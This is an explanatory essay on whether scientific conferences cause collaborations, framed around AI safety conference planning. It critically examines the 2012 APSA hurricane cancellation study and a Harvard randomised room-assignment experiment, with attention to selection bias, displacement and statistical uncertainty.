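# Do Scientific Conferences Cause Collaborations and Careers? The Causal Evidence and What It Implies for AI Safety Conferences

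## Why it is hard to tell whether conferences cause collaborations

At scientific conferences, researchers present their work, hear about other people's and talk between sessions. Conferences range from seminars for a few dozen invited guests to annual meetings of several thousand people, and some double as job fairs. Attendees often credit them with starting collaborations. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) describes one example. In 2013 the cell biologist William Earnshaw happened to hear Job Dekker and Leonid Mirny present their joint work on chromosomes. He thought his laboratory could improve their computational models, so he approached them after the talk. In 2018 the three laboratories published a paper together in *Science*.

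Earnshaw and Dekker might have written the paper without the conference. Earnshaw could have read about the work a few months later, or run into Dekker at the next meeting. Nobody can rerun 2013 to find out. Researchers can instead compare many pairs of participants who could collaborate, but it is hard to find pairs who did not meet but otherwise resemble the pairs who did.

AI safety conferences bring together people who work on reducing risks from AI, fund that work or want to enter it. Attendees come to exchange research and find collaborators or jobs. Organisers need to know whether these conferences create connections or just gather people who would have found one another anyway. Funders need to know too, because they cannot spend the money they grant to a conference on salaries or research.

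### Selection

Suppose that 1,000 pairs of researchers work on closely related problems, and that 5 percent of them will write a paper together next year whether or not they attend a conference. Another 9,000 pairs have less in common, and 0.5 percent of them will. A conference that has no effect on collaboration still attracts people who share interests, so both members attend in 600 of the close pairs and 400 of the distant ones. The 1,000 pairs at the conference go on to write 32 papers, a rate of 3.2 percent. The other 9,000 pairs write 63, a rate of 0.7 percent. The pairs who attended collaborate more than four times as often, even though attending made no difference.

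This bias is selection: people who attend, or who meet, already differ from those who do not.

*Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (Staudt, Schumm and colleagues, 2013) studied seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl, an invitation-only computer science conference centre. For each seminar, it compared the researchers who attended with those who were invited but didn't come, tracking both groups year by year through DBLP, a database of about 1.5 million computer science publications. This is a much better comparison than attendees against everybody else, because the organisers had picked both groups. Attendees and absentees published about equally and had similar numbers of coauthors.

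Staudt and colleagues measured collaboration among attendees and among absentees in two ways: the share of each group's coauthored papers that involved two or more of its members, and the share of all pairs in the group that had written together. Attendees scored higher on both measures after the seminar, but they had also scored higher before it. Anyone who looked only at the later years would have credited the seminar with ties that attendees already had, and those ties may have been part of why they accepted the invitation.

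Comparing attendees before and after a seminar would have been misleading in a different way. Productivity tended to rise in the years before a seminar and for a few years after it, then tended to fall, among both attendees and absentees. Staudt and colleagues suggest that organisers invite people who are near a peak of activity. Such people would seem to have declined some years later, whatever effect the seminar had on them.

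When the researchers compared attendees with absentees over time, they found no lasting rise in collaboration. They also found none at ten seminars whose guests did not already share a conference, or among people with five years of publications or fewer, where a rise should have been easiest to see. This is decent evidence against a large change in who works with whom, but weak evidence against a small one, because the measures describe whole groups and one or two new pairs per seminar would barely move them. The matching was also rough, since the researchers linked people to papers by name and found a matching author for 72 percent of invitees. They conclude only that a single seminar does not alter the network in ways that these measures can detect.

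Selection also affects whom attendees talk to at a conference. *Building connections* (2019), a study of how scientists meet during a conference, treats encounters as choices that people make quickly and with different networking strategies. Two attendees may talk for an hour because they were already inclined to work together. Selection could therefore explain a correlation between talking and later coauthorship, just as it could explain one between attending and later coauthorship.

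Statistical controls are of limited help. Minondo (2020), in *Comments are welcome*, studied 685 published papers by new economics PhDs and found that papers presented at more conferences had appeared in better journals. But stronger scholars get more invitations to speak, and people present their most promising work. When Minondo controlled for the number of seminars and the number of colleagues thanked in each paper for comments, the link with conferences disappeared. This suggests selection, but some of those colleagues may have given their comments at a conference, in which case the controls also removed part of the conferences' effect. It is hard to tell from such observational data which happened.

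### Four outcomes, and displacement

"Conferences help people collaborate" can mean at least four things: that two people who have never worked together start to, that a pair produces more or better work than it otherwise would have, that the total output of everyone involved goes up, or that somebody gets a job. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, but people who defend or attack conferences often switch between them.

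*A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* tested week-long "Innovation Labs" for early-career medical researchers. Scholars with a place in a lab reported more grant proposals than the control group, but the trial found no evident effect on the size of their collaboration networks, one of the main outcomes the labs were meant to change. The labs would therefore have looked like a success or a failure depending on which of the two outcomes was measured.

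Displacement occurs when a new collaboration or hire replaces another one instead of adding to the total, so a conference can create new pairs of collaborators without increasing total output. Suppose Ana has time for one joint project this year. At a conference she meets Ben and writes a paper with him, but if she had stayed at home, she would have written one with Carla, who works down the corridor. The conference caused the paper with Ben but didn't change the number of papers. Hiring works the same way when a laboratory has one vacancy. If a candidate gets the job through a conversation at a poster session, that candidate takes the place of an unknown runner-up who would otherwise have been hired.

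A conference can still be valuable when it displaces other collaborations. Ben may be a much better match for Ana than Carla, whom Ana would have worked with mainly because their offices were close. The benefit would then be better work, which a count of new pairs doesn't measure. To detect displacement, a researcher has to track participants' collaborations with people outside the conference as well as inside it.

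### Pairs and rare outcomes

A meeting of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with *n* − 1 others and halving the product avoids counting every pair twice. Four hundred people therefore form 79,800 pairs. Doubling the attendance to 800 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 319,600.

Very few pairs of conference attendees ever collaborate. The 2009 annual meeting of the American Political Science Association had 4,007 participants, who could form 8,026,021 pairs. Campos, Leon and McQuillin report in *Lost in the Storm* that about six in every 100,000 of these pairs, some 480 in total, went on to write together. Collaborations among three people are also rare. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (2026) reports that across four small conferences in the Scialog series, 52 groups of three collaborated and 113,908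 other possible groups did not.

With outcomes this rare, a large relative effect can mean very few additional collaborations. Suppose that at the meeting of 400, the baseline rate, meaning the share of pairs who would collaborate without the encounter in question, is 0.05 percent. That gives about 40 collaborations. A change to the programme that raises the rate by 50 percent adds 0.025 percentage points, or about 20 pairs. If the baseline rate were 0.01 percent, the same relative increase would add about four pairs.

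Four pairs are also nearly impossible to distinguish from luck. A meeting that produces eight collaborations in an average year will quite often produce five or eleven by chance. Even careful experiments in this field therefore have wide margins of error, and a study that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one.

These effects can still be important. Forty collaborating pairs can involve up to 80 people, a fifth of everyone at that meeting, and 20 extra research projects may be well worth the three days. To judge a relative figure, readers also need the baseline rate and the number of pairs.

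### The comparisons that researchers use

The better studies all look for something other than the participants' own wishes that decided who met whom.

In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting because a hurricane was approaching, and Campos and colleagues compared the people on that year's programme with participants in meetings that took place. This was a natural experiment, in which an outside event determines who is exposed to something for reasons unrelated to the outcome. They analysed it using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. In a made-up example, the share of participants who later write with another participant falls from 20 to 15 percent at the cancelled meeting and from 18 to 17 percent at a similar meeting elsewhere. The estimated effect of the cancellation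 is the five-point fall minus the one-point fall, a loss of four percentage points. The subtraction removes any permanent differences between the two meetings. The method assumes that without the storm both shares would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that year without the storm, so researchers check whether the shares at the two meetings had moved together in earlier years.

Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020), in *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, apply the same method to cheaper travel. They compare collaboration between chemists at different American universities before and after Southwest, a low-cost airline, began flying between them. The design is useful because Southwest did not choose its routes to suit particular chemists. But cheaper flights also make it easier to visit a laboratory or run experiments together, so the estimate is for the effect of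 meeting in person generally, not of conferences specifically.

Random assignment removes more doubt. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned scientists at a Harvard medical symposium to separate rooms and counted which pairs later appeared on the same grant application. Sharing a room lowers search costs, the time and effort it takes to find and assess a possible collaborator. Because chance alone determined who shared a room, pairs in the same room and pairs in different rooms should be alike on average in both measured and unmeasured characteristics.

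Sharing a room only gives two people an opportunity to talk. If, say, 30 of 10,000 same-room pairs apply together and 20 of 10,000 different-room pairs do, the difference of 0.1 percentage points is the intention-to-treat effect, meaning the effect of being given the opportunity, whether or not it is used. If only a quarter of the same-room pairs spoke, none of the different-room pairs did, and a shared room matters only through conversation, then the whole difference must come from that quarter. The effect of a conversation is therefore 0.1 divided by 0.25, or 0.4 percentage points. Room assignment serves here as an instrumental variable, a source of random variation in exposure (in this case, conversation) that lets researchers estimate the effect of the exposure itself. The 0.4 estimate is too high if sharing a room also leads to joint applications in other ways, such as by letting people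 read a stranger's poster from across the room. The calculation also requires a record of who spoke, which Lane and colleagues have for the Harvard symposium from electronic badges that logged interactions. Organisers may care more about the intention-to-treat effect, since they control the room list but not the conversations.

The same dilution affects the hurricane study, because a conference programme lists coauthors who never intended to travel. They would not have met anyone there even if the meeting had gone ahead, so including them pulls the estimate towards zero.

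Other conferences routinely assign people to discussion groups. *Catalyzing collaborations* (2021) generated alternative schedules that the organisers of one such conference could have used. It then tested whether the pairs who eventually collaborated had spent more time together under the real schedule than they would have under the alternatives. If time together had no effect, the real schedule should have given these pairs more time together than about half of the alternatives would have.

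When nothing random affects who attends, researchers can compare attendees with similar people who did not attend. Chai and Freeman did this for the Gordon Research Conferences, a prestigious series in the natural sciences. ESSEC Knowledge's *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)* reports that their study included over 1,200 attendees from 15 conferences. Matching can make the two groups similar in recorded traits, such as past publications, but not in their desire for new collaborators, which might itself lead someone to attend a conference.

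The last design uses scheduling conflicts. *Intentional and serendipitous diffusion of ideas* (Teplitskiy, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a scheduling application in which users at 25 computer science conferences marked the papers that interested them. When two of those papers are presented at the same time, a person can hear only one, so the other serves as a comparison that interested them equally but that they had less exposure to. The study measures the spread of ideas, which may lead to collaboration, but it does not measure collaboration itself.

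### Attending, or meeting one person instead of another

These designs address two different questions, and the difference matters more than the technical details of estimating effects. The cancelled meeting and the matched non-attendees provide evidence on whether attending at all makes a difference. Random rooms and assigned groups are evidence on whether it matters which other attendees a person meets once there.

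Sharing a room at an event can strongly affect who collaborates with whom even if the event does not increase the total number of collaborations. Suppose every participant was going to apply for the grant with exactly one partner, and people tend to pick someone from their own room. Same-room pairs will then collaborate far more often than different-room pairs, but the total number of joint applications will be the same as if the event had not been held. Displacement even widens the gap between the two groups, since each switch from a partner in another room to one in the same room adds a same-room collaboration and removes a different-room one. Boudreau and colleagues therefore decline to say whether events like theirs raise scientific productivity overall.

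An organiser who has already booked the venue and is assigning people to rooms still needs to know how room assignments affect collaboration. A funder deciding whether to pay for the venue needs to know what would happen without the conference, and a cancelled meeting comes closer to showing that. But the storm cancelled the panels, dinners and corridor conversations all at once, so nobody can tell which of them would have produced the missing papers.

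## The cancelled 2012 political science meeting

The American Political Science Association (APSA) was due to open its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans on 30 August, but cancelled it at less than 48 hours' notice because of Hurricane Isaac. On the afternoon of 29 August, the centre of the storm was about 35 nautical miles from the city, according to the National Hurricane Center.

The organisers had published the programme before the storm formed, so the names of the 4,203 people who were due to take part are public. They missed the conference because of the weather, which is unrelated to their choice of coauthors.

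Campos and colleagues looked at what the 2012 participants wrote over the next four years. To estimate what they would have written in an ordinary year, they used earlier APSA meetings and, as a control, the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA). MPSA meets in April, so its 2012 meeting ended four months before the storm. The two meetings are the largest in political science and follow almost the same format, with four days of panels, posters and workshops. But MPSA draws about 5,000 participants a year, compared with APSA's 4,200, and its participants have published less. Difference-in-differences removes these gaps if they stay constant.

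### The data

Campos and colleagues studied the 17,467 people listed in the APSA and MPSA programmes from 2009 to 2012 as authors, chairs or discussants (who comment on the papers) in panel sessions. Many of them appear in several programmes, and each of the 36,956 appearances is one observation.

To find out who later wrote together, the researchers searched 113,895 working papers on the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), a website where scholars post drafts. They also searched 199,692 articles from 155 political science journals and from leading journals in five neighbouring fields.

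Political science papers take years to appear, so a conference probably doesn't affect a paper that comes out three months later. The researchers therefore skipped the first year after each meeting and counted working papers from the following two years. For journal articles, which take longer, they used two full calendar years beginning between two and three years after the meeting. For the cancelled meeting, they counted working papers from September 2013 to August 2015 and articles from January 2015 to December 2016. The count misses slower projects, such as one that took five years to reach a journal and never appeared as a working paper.

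They also left out pairs who were presenting a paper together at the meeting, because the later publication of that paper would have looked like a new collaboration. As a result, the study can't detect whether a conference spurs a team presenting there to start another project.

The cancellation could also have reduced the number of joint working papers by making participants less likely to post drafts online, even if they collaborated just as much. In an April 2017 draft, Campos and colleagues report finding no sign that the cancellation changed how often participants posted papers they had written alone.

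### The regression

The main equation is:

*Y*ᵢₛₜ = α + β₁[*s* = APSA][*t* = 2012] + β₂[*s* = APSA] + θₜ + φᵢ + λ*X*ᵢₜ + νᵢₛₜ

Here *i* is a person, *s* is one of the two conference series and *t* is a year. A statement in square brackets equals 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false.

- *Y*ᵢₛₜ is the outcome. It equals 1 if the person later wrote with another participant in the same meeting, and 0 otherwise.
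- α is a constant, the starting level from which everything else adds or subtracts.
- β₁ is the effect of the cancellation. The two brackets multiply to 1 only for people on the APSA programme in 2012.
- β₂ absorbs any lasting difference between APSA and MPSA.
- θₜ absorbs whatever changed at both meetings in a given year, such as a general rise in coauthorship.
- φᵢ is a separate constant for each person, which economists call an individual fixed effect. It absorbs everything about that person that doesn't change, such as a liking for joint work.
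- *X*ᵢₜ holds things about the person that do change: earlier publications (weighted by the journals' citation rates), the number of earlier coauthors, how many of those coauthors are on the same programme, and the size of the person's institution.
- νᵢₛₜ is everything left over.

Since the outcome is either 0 or 1, each coefficient reads directly as a change in probability.

Because the regression includes individual fixed effects, only people who appear in the data more than once contribute to the estimate of β₁. For a researcher who was on the APSA programme in both 2010 and 2012, the regression compares what she wrote with other participants after 2010 with what she wrote with them after 2012. It then compares that change with the same kind of change among people at MPSA.

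### Who stopped writing with whom

The estimate of β₁ is −0.024, meaning that the cancellation lowered a participant's chance of later writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points. The average chance across all eight meetings was 15.6 percent, and Campos and colleagues put the relative fall at about 16 percent. The same gap is an 18 percent rise when measured from the lower rate of 13.2 percent, so both figures are cited.

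The standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance, is 0.88 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 4.1 points. Comparing simple averages for whole groups, instead of following the same people, gives a smaller fall of 1.6 points.

The table splits the result by type of coauthor. "Sure participants" are people listed in a programme as a sole author, chair or discussant, who must therefore have planned to come. The rates overlap because one person can have several coauthors. Changes are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

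| Later wrote with a participant who was... | Average rate (%) | Change, everyone listed | Change, sure participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| anyone at the same meeting | 15.63 | −2.41 (0.88) | −2.44 (1.07) |
| from the same institution | 5.84 | −0.85 (0.64) | +0.29 (0.77) |
| from a different institution | 12.05 | −2.19 (0.83) | −2.68 (1.01) |
| in the same session | 1.81 | −0.20 (0.43) | +0.12 (0.54) |
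| in the same theme | 4.89 | −2.47 (0.69) | −1.21 (0.83) |
| in a different theme | 12.81 | −1.19 (0.87) | −1.88 (1.06) |
| an existing coauthor | 3.43 | −0.52 (0.54) | −0.90 (0.65) |
| a new coauthor | 14.05 | −1.85 (0.84) | −1.63 (1.03) |

The results are most robust when coauthorships are split by whether the coauthors share an institution. Coauthorship between people at different institutions fell by 17 to 25 percent, depending on the sample and the controls, and the fall is statistically significant in both columns. Coauthorship between colleagues at the same institution did not fall detectably, which makes sense, since they can talk at work without travelling to a conference.

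The result for themes is shakier. APSA sorts its panels into 52 main themes, such as political psychology or conflict processes. Among everyone listed, the cancellation roughly halved the chance of coauthoring with somebody in the same theme, which Campos and colleagues describe as a conference doubling that chance. Among sure participants, the estimated fall is half as large and not significant. If meeting in person caused the effect, it should be at least as strong among people who were definitely going to attend.

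Cancelling the sessions made no detectable difference to whether people in the same session later wrote together. Campos and colleagues call this result curious. A session puts a handful of people with closely related papers in one room for a couple of hours, so it should be the part of a conference most likely to produce coauthors. They also looked separately at presenters and their discussants, presenters and their chairs, and presenters on the same panel, and found no detectable effect for any of these pairs.

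In the appendix to the Campos and colleagues study, pairs in the same session made up 0.2 percent of all pairs but 8.2 percent of the pairs who went on to publish together, about 40 times their share. The comparison with the cancelled year suggests that most of this difference is due to selection. Organisers put people on a panel together because their work is close, and such people tend to write together anyway. An analysis based only on those two figures would therefore have greatly overstated how much sessions create collaborations.

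Still, this null result is weak. People rarely coauthor with someone from their own session, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.0 point to a gain of about 0.6, on an average rate of 1.8. Sessions could cause half of these coauthorships and the effect might go undetected. Boudreau and colleagues did find a strong effect of sharing a room at the Harvard symposium, where the people in a room had not been chosen for their similarity.

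Campos and colleagues also write that conferences seem to help new coauthors more than existing ones, but the table doesn't really support this. The fall in new coauthorships is statistically significant and the fall in repeat coauthorships isn't, but repeat coauthorships are much rarer to begin with, and the relative falls are similar, at 13 and 15 percent. Some of the "new" pairs had also probably been working together before the conference. Of the roughly 3,200 such pairs who published together across the eight meetings, about 570 had already published another joint article between the meeting and the start of the counting window.

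### Seventy-six pairs, not seventy-six papers

Going by the trend at the two meetings, participants in the cancelled meeting would have formed 624 collaborating pairs, but they formed 548. The shortfall of 76 pairs is about one for every 55 of the 4,203 people on the programme.

Each pair has two members, so the average participant lost about 0.036 coauthors. This is the same effect as the 16 percent fall, counted in coauthors. At that rate, somebody would have to attend about 28 meetings like this one to gain one extra coauthor from among the other participants, at least within the period the study covers.

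The figure of 76 is also imprecise. Campos and colleagues ran a second regression on all 86 million pairs from the eight meetings, controlling for whether the two people shared an institution or had written together before. The estimated fall was 0.74 pairs per 100,000, or about 65 lost pairs among the 8.8 million at the cancelled meeting, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to 130. That interval is probably too narrow, because this regression's standard errors are calculated as if the pairs were independent, although each person belongs to more than 4,000 of them.

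*Times Higher Education* reported in April 2017 that the storm had led to 76 academic papers "never seeing the light of day". In a draft from the same month, the researchers described them as "pairwise collaborations". A paper by four participants contains six pairs, so 76 pairs could mean far fewer than 76 papers. More importantly, people who lost one coauthor could still have written a paper with another.

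Campos and colleagues tested for this displacement by counting everything that participants published in the same two calendar years, whoever the coauthors were. If the lost collaborations were a pure loss, total output should have fallen with them. The estimated changes per person are as follows:

- papers with another participant: −0.024
- joint papers without any other participant: +0.018
- papers written alone: −0.005
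- all published papers: −0.010

None of these estimates is statistically significant, but their signs are what displacement would produce. At face value, papers with outsiders offset about three quarters of the missing papers with participants, and about 60 percent among people who attended only one of the two meetings in a year.

The evidence is clearer for the number of new coauthors. In the same group, the cancellation reduced the number of new coauthors from the meeting by 0.056 per person (*p* = 0.005). The estimated change in the total number of new coauthors was +0.008, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who couldn't meet in New Orleans seem to have found new coauthors elsewhere.

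Some papers may still have been lost. The confidence interval for total publications, multiplied by 4,203 participants, runs from about 210 fewer papers to about 130 more, counting a paper once for each participant who wrote it. That range includes both a loss of 76 papers and no loss. As Campos and colleagues say, missing one conference is a small event in anybody's publishing career. The study shows that the conference changed who wrote with whom, but it has too little data to show whether the conference changed how much they wrote. The limited evidence on that question points mostly to replacement.

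### Better journals

If a conference mainly swaps one coauthor for another, its value depends on whether the swap is an improvement. Campos and colleagues compared the journals in which 3,828 pairs published together after one of the eight meetings. Pairs from the cancelled meeting published in journals that ranked about five places lower, on a scale from 1 to 149, than the other pairs did. They were 9 percentage points less likely to publish in a journal from the top quarter and 7 points more likely to publish in one from the third quarter.

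There are two obvious explanations. People may choose better coauthors when they can meet a few thousand candidates, or existing coauthors may improve their paper by working on it together in person for an afternoon. An organiser would want to know which, because better matching is a reason to arrange introductions, while helping existing coauthors is a reason to provide quiet rooms with tables. The 2017 draft left the question open. The published article favours better matching and offers two pieces of evidence for it.

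The first concerns clustering, the extent to which a person's coauthors have also written with one another. For example, four coauthors form six pairs. If two of those pairs have written together, the researcher's clustering coefficient is 2/6, or about 0.33. A high value means the researcher works inside a clique. If conferences help people find partners outside their clique, clustering should fall more after a meeting that takes place than after one that is cancelled.

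This is roughly what happened. Clustering fell over time in all eight groups of participants, and among the four APSA groups it fell least after the cancelled meeting. In a regression with individual fixed effects, participants in the cancelled meeting had clustering coefficients 0.006 higher than expected (*p* = 0.107). Among people who attended only one meeting that year, the difference was 0.021 (*p* = 0.04).

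The yearly figures make this less convincing. After the 2009 and 2010 meetings, clustering fell by about 0.02 more among APSA participants than among MPSA participants. After the 2011 and 2012 meetings, it fell by nearly the same amount in both groups. So the gap between the two conferences closed with the 2011 meeting, a year before the hurricane. That makes the change hard to attribute to the hurricane, although the regression adjusts for things that these raw figures don't.

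Campos and colleagues also tested the rival explanation, that conferences improve papers by giving coauthors a chance to meet. Coauthors could have discussed their paper in New Orleans only if at least two of them were sure participants. If such talks improve papers, the cancellation should have harmed these papers more than multi-author papers with only one sure participant. They found no difference between the two groups in the chance of publication or the quality of the journal.

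That test would have missed quite a large difference. The margin of error on the chance of publication is about eight percentage points either way, and the comparison of journals uses 206 published papers. The test also covers only papers that were ready to present, while conversation between coauthors probably matters most when a project is half-formed.

The results by type of pair don't clearly support the matching explanation either. The loss of journal quality seems to fall on new coauthors and on people at different institutions, as that explanation predicts, but the difference between these groups and existing coauthors and colleagues is not statistically significant. When Campos and colleagues also count the roughly 570 pairs who had published together before the window opened as existing coauthors, the estimated loss is larger for existing coauthors than for new ones. They acknowledge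 that the meeting could have helped those pairs by letting them talk, or by reviving good partnerships that are hard to keep up at a distance.

Better matching is therefore plausible, and the evidence slightly favours it. But the difference of five places in journal rank doesn't account for displacement, because it covers only papers by two participants and leaves out those that participants wrote with outsiders instead. If a participant who missed a good coauthor in New Orleans found an equally good one at a workshop in Chicago, nothing was lost, yet the comparison would still show the participants' joint papers in worse journals. The average journal rank of everything each participant published would have been more informative.

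### Testing the design

The programmes don't show which author of a joint paper planned to travel. To see how much coauthors who weren't planning to go dilute the estimate, Campos and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 69 percent of appearances that belong to sure participants. The fall was again 2.4 points, from a slightly lower average rate. They note that this restriction introduces its own bias, because it excludes people who appeared only as coauthors, and those people are the most inclined to joint work. In a third version, they kept everyone but gave less weight to people with more coauthors on their paper, who were less likely to be the one travelling. The fall was then 2.2 points.

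People who attended both meetings cause a different problem. More than a quarter of the appearances belong to someone who was on the APSA and MPSA programmes in the same year. Two such people could have met at MPSA in April 2012, and if they wrote a paper together, it counts for both meetings. If the storm stopped them from writing together, the paper is missing from both counts, so the control group falls too. Either way the estimate shrinks. When the researchers dropped these people, the fall grew to 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of the average rate of only 10.3 percent. Missing a conference may matter a good deal more than the headline figure implies for people who have just one big conference a year.

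A boycott also complicates the evidence from 2012. Because Louisiana refused to recognise same-sex marriages, 1,109 academics had signed a petition against holding the meeting there. About half of them are in the data, and only 30 registered for New Orleans. If the rest had switched to MPSA, they could have raised collaboration in the control group in the same year as the storm. Campos and colleagues found no such switch, and they report that the petitioners resembled other participants on observable characteristics. But participants whose likely partners joined the boycott had fewer people on the programme to write with regardless of the storm, and any resulting drop in collaboration would look like an effect of the cancellation. The control for earlier coauthors on the same programme should account for part of this, but not for the absence of partners whom participants had yet to meet.

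The researchers also checked six other characteristics of the 2012 participants and found only one that was unusual. People with no earlier publications were 3 percentage points more common than expected. Such people probably write fewer joint papers, so their larger share could make the cancellation's effect look bigger than it was, but the difference is too small to explain the result. If unpublished participants were 20 percentage points less likely to write with someone from the meeting, which would be a huge gap, the extra 3 percentage points would lower the average by 0.6 points, and the individual fixed effects remove much of that.

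Mistaken name matches are a lesser worry. The researchers linked people to papers by first and last name, and hand-checked the joint papers of anyone whose name might belong to several people. Excluding everyone with a common surname, such as Smith or Wang, reduces the main estimate to 2.2 points.

A harder problem is that only one meeting was cancelled. The standard errors allow for the same person appearing several times, but they treat different people at one meeting as independent. That assumption fails if something else, possibly the boycott, affected the 2012 APSA participants as a whole. The jump in clustering in 2011 shows that the gap between these two conferences can change without a storm. A similar shock in 2012 would be included in the estimate of β₁, and having thousands of participants would not average it out.

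Calculating the standard errors by meeting instead of by person wouldn't solve this. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) explain in *Inference with few treated units* that the usual formula estimates uncertainty from how much the affected groups differ from one another, so it doesn't work when there is only one. In their simulation with one affected unit and 100 unaffected ones, a test that should give a false positive 5 percent of the time gave one 84 percent of the time.

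Newer methods get round this by using information from the unaffected groups, but they need more of those groups than this study has. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (Lau and Li, 2025) proposes a test that works with as few as two control groups, but Campos and colleagues have only one control series. Methods that use earlier years instead typically need many years, and here there are three. Adding other political science conferences as controls would be the natural fix. Until someone does that, the true margin of error around the 2.4 points is wider than 0.7 to 4.1 by an unknown amount.

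The cancellation remains the most likely cause of most of the fall in papers that the 2012 participants wrote with one another. If they had simply become less productive, or less keen on joint work, their papers with outsiders should have fallen too, but the study found that those papers didn't fall and may have risen. A rival explanation would have to account for participants writing less with one another in particular, which is what a cancelled meeting should cause. The boycott could also have caused this, but only 30 of the petitioners had registered, and total attendance was in line with other years.

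The cancellation also affected only one edition of an annual event. Participants could meet at MPSA the following April or at the next APSA meeting, and a paper they started there could still appear within the window. The estimate therefore measures the effect of skipping a year, which is probably smaller than the effect of having no conference at all. In addition, political scientists often work alone. Sole authors wrote 71 percent of the papers at these two conferences.

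Leon and McQuillin used the cancellation to study whether papers lose citations when their authors can't present them. The cancellation also eliminated the job interviews that APSA hosts alongside the panels. Nobody seems to have published a replication or re-analysis of the coauthorship results, so almost all the checks on those results come from the researchers who produced them.

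## Random room assignment at a Harvard medical symposium

In early 2012, Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers at Harvard Medical School to rooms for an evening symposium. They had worked with the school's administrators to build this experiment into a grant competition, which offered up to 15 grants of $50,000, plus a few prizes of $2,000, for new medical uses of advanced imaging such as MRI and PET scans. Every application needed at least two investigators, and because few people understand both the scanners and the diseases, many applicants had reason to look for a partner outside their own specialty.

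At least one of those investigators had to attend a symposium, which the school ran on three consecutive nights from 31 January 2012. Each participant came on one night, except for a few imaging experts who came more than once. Total attendance was 402. Each evening began with a half-hour talk for everyone, after which participants split into four rooms of 28 to 43 people for two 45-minute poster sessions. Between the sessions, people from all the rooms mixed over refreshments for 15 minutes. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned each person's room and poster position.

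On their posters, participants answered three questions in at most 300 characters each: what they wanted to find out, why it mattered and what the research needed to succeed. Half the people in a room stood by their posters while the other half walked around, and then they swapped.

Afterwards everybody received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three nights. Two people in different rooms could therefore read each other's ideas and get in touch before the application deadline on 8 March, five weeks after the last session. If they came on the same night, they had also heard the same talk and could have met in the break. They missed only the 90 minutes in a room together, so the experiment measures what those minutes add to the talk, the short break and the booklet.

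### Eight extra pairs

Boudreau and colleagues compared pairs of people who attended on the same night, and counted a co-application whenever both appeared on the same grant application. The table shows how many pairs applied together, both overall and split by clinical area, the branch of medicine that a participant's idea concerned, such as neurology or oncology. The counts by clinical area are calculated from the percentages the researchers report.

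| Pairs who attended on the same night | Same room | Different rooms |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 19 of 6,702 (0.28%) | 33 of 19,962 (0.17%) |
| Same clinical area | 11 of about 820 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,380 (0.4%) |
| Different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,880 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,590 (0.14%) |

Overall, the researchers report that 0.28 percent of same-room pairs applied together, compared with 0.16 percent of other pairs. That is an increase of 75 percent, or 72 percent when calculated from the raw counts. If sharing a room had made no difference, about 11 same-room pairs would have applied together, so room sharing added about eight. Only six of the 52 pairs that applied together had published together before.

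Pairs of researchers who worked at the same hospital were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to apply together, which is three times the effect of sharing a room. Pairs who had published together before were about 12 points more likely to do so. These two figures are only correlations, but they suggest that 90 minutes in a room has a small influence compared with an existing relationship.

With only eight pairs, luck matters a lot. If three of the 19 same-room pairs had landed in different rooms, the rise would have been 32 percent instead of 72. Karim Lakhani, one of the researchers, acknowledges in *The Challenge and the Opportunity of Designing & Executing Field Experiments* that a relatively small number of collaborations drive the effect.

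The published article makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The main regression gives a difference of 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.0007. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.0012 ± 1.96 × 0.0007 = −0.0002 to 0.0026

Dividing by the baseline rate of 0.0016 gives a range from an 11 percent fall to a 160 percent rise. That range includes zero, but the interval Boudreau and colleagues report, 4 to 112 percent, does not.

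These two intervals can't both describe the same estimate. The researchers mark the estimate as significant at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level, so its 95 percent interval must include zero. The interval they report is also centred on 58 percent instead of 75, so it may come from a different version of the regression. When they control for characteristics such as shared hospitals and earlier coauthorship, the estimate rises slightly to 0.0014, which is borderline significant at the 5 percent level.

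A cruder check supports the same conclusion. Same-room pairs made up a quarter of all pairs, so we would expect about 13 of the 52 co-applying pairs to have shared a room by chance. The probability of 19 or more doing so by chance is about 1 in 22.

Sharing a room probably helped. The assignment was random, the effect is in the expected direction, and chance alone would rarely produce a result this large. But the true effect could be close to nothing, or more than double the baseline rate. A World Bank blog post about an earlier draft called the result somewhat surprising for such a light intervention, because the post's author had struggled to find effects in other experiments that made it easier for people to find jobs.

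### People in the same clinical area

As the bottom row of the table shows, sharing a room made no difference among pairs from different clinical areas. The whole effect comes from pairs in the same clinical area. Those who shared a room had 11 co-applications, compared with about three expected at the rate for pairs in different rooms.

Boudreau and colleagues describe this as a rise from 0.35 to 0.94 percent. The 0.94 seems to be the increase itself, in percentage points, since 11 of about 820 pairs is 1.3 percent.

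This is a little odd, because two neurologists at Harvard should find each other without a symposium more easily than a neurologist and a heart specialist would. The researchers suggest that even close colleagues knew little about one another's current plans. People in the same clinical area may also find it easier to turn a conversation into a proposal, because they share training and vocabulary. Or a researcher may meet somebody interesting from another area but decide that moving into it would take too much effort.

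The result may also be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues tested whether the effect of sharing a room varied with seven kinds of characteristic, including academic rank, gender, hospital and earlier coauthorship. They made ten comparisons, and only the one for clinical area was significant at the 5 percent level. If none of the characteristics mattered and the ten tests were independent, at least one would be significant about 40 percent of the time.

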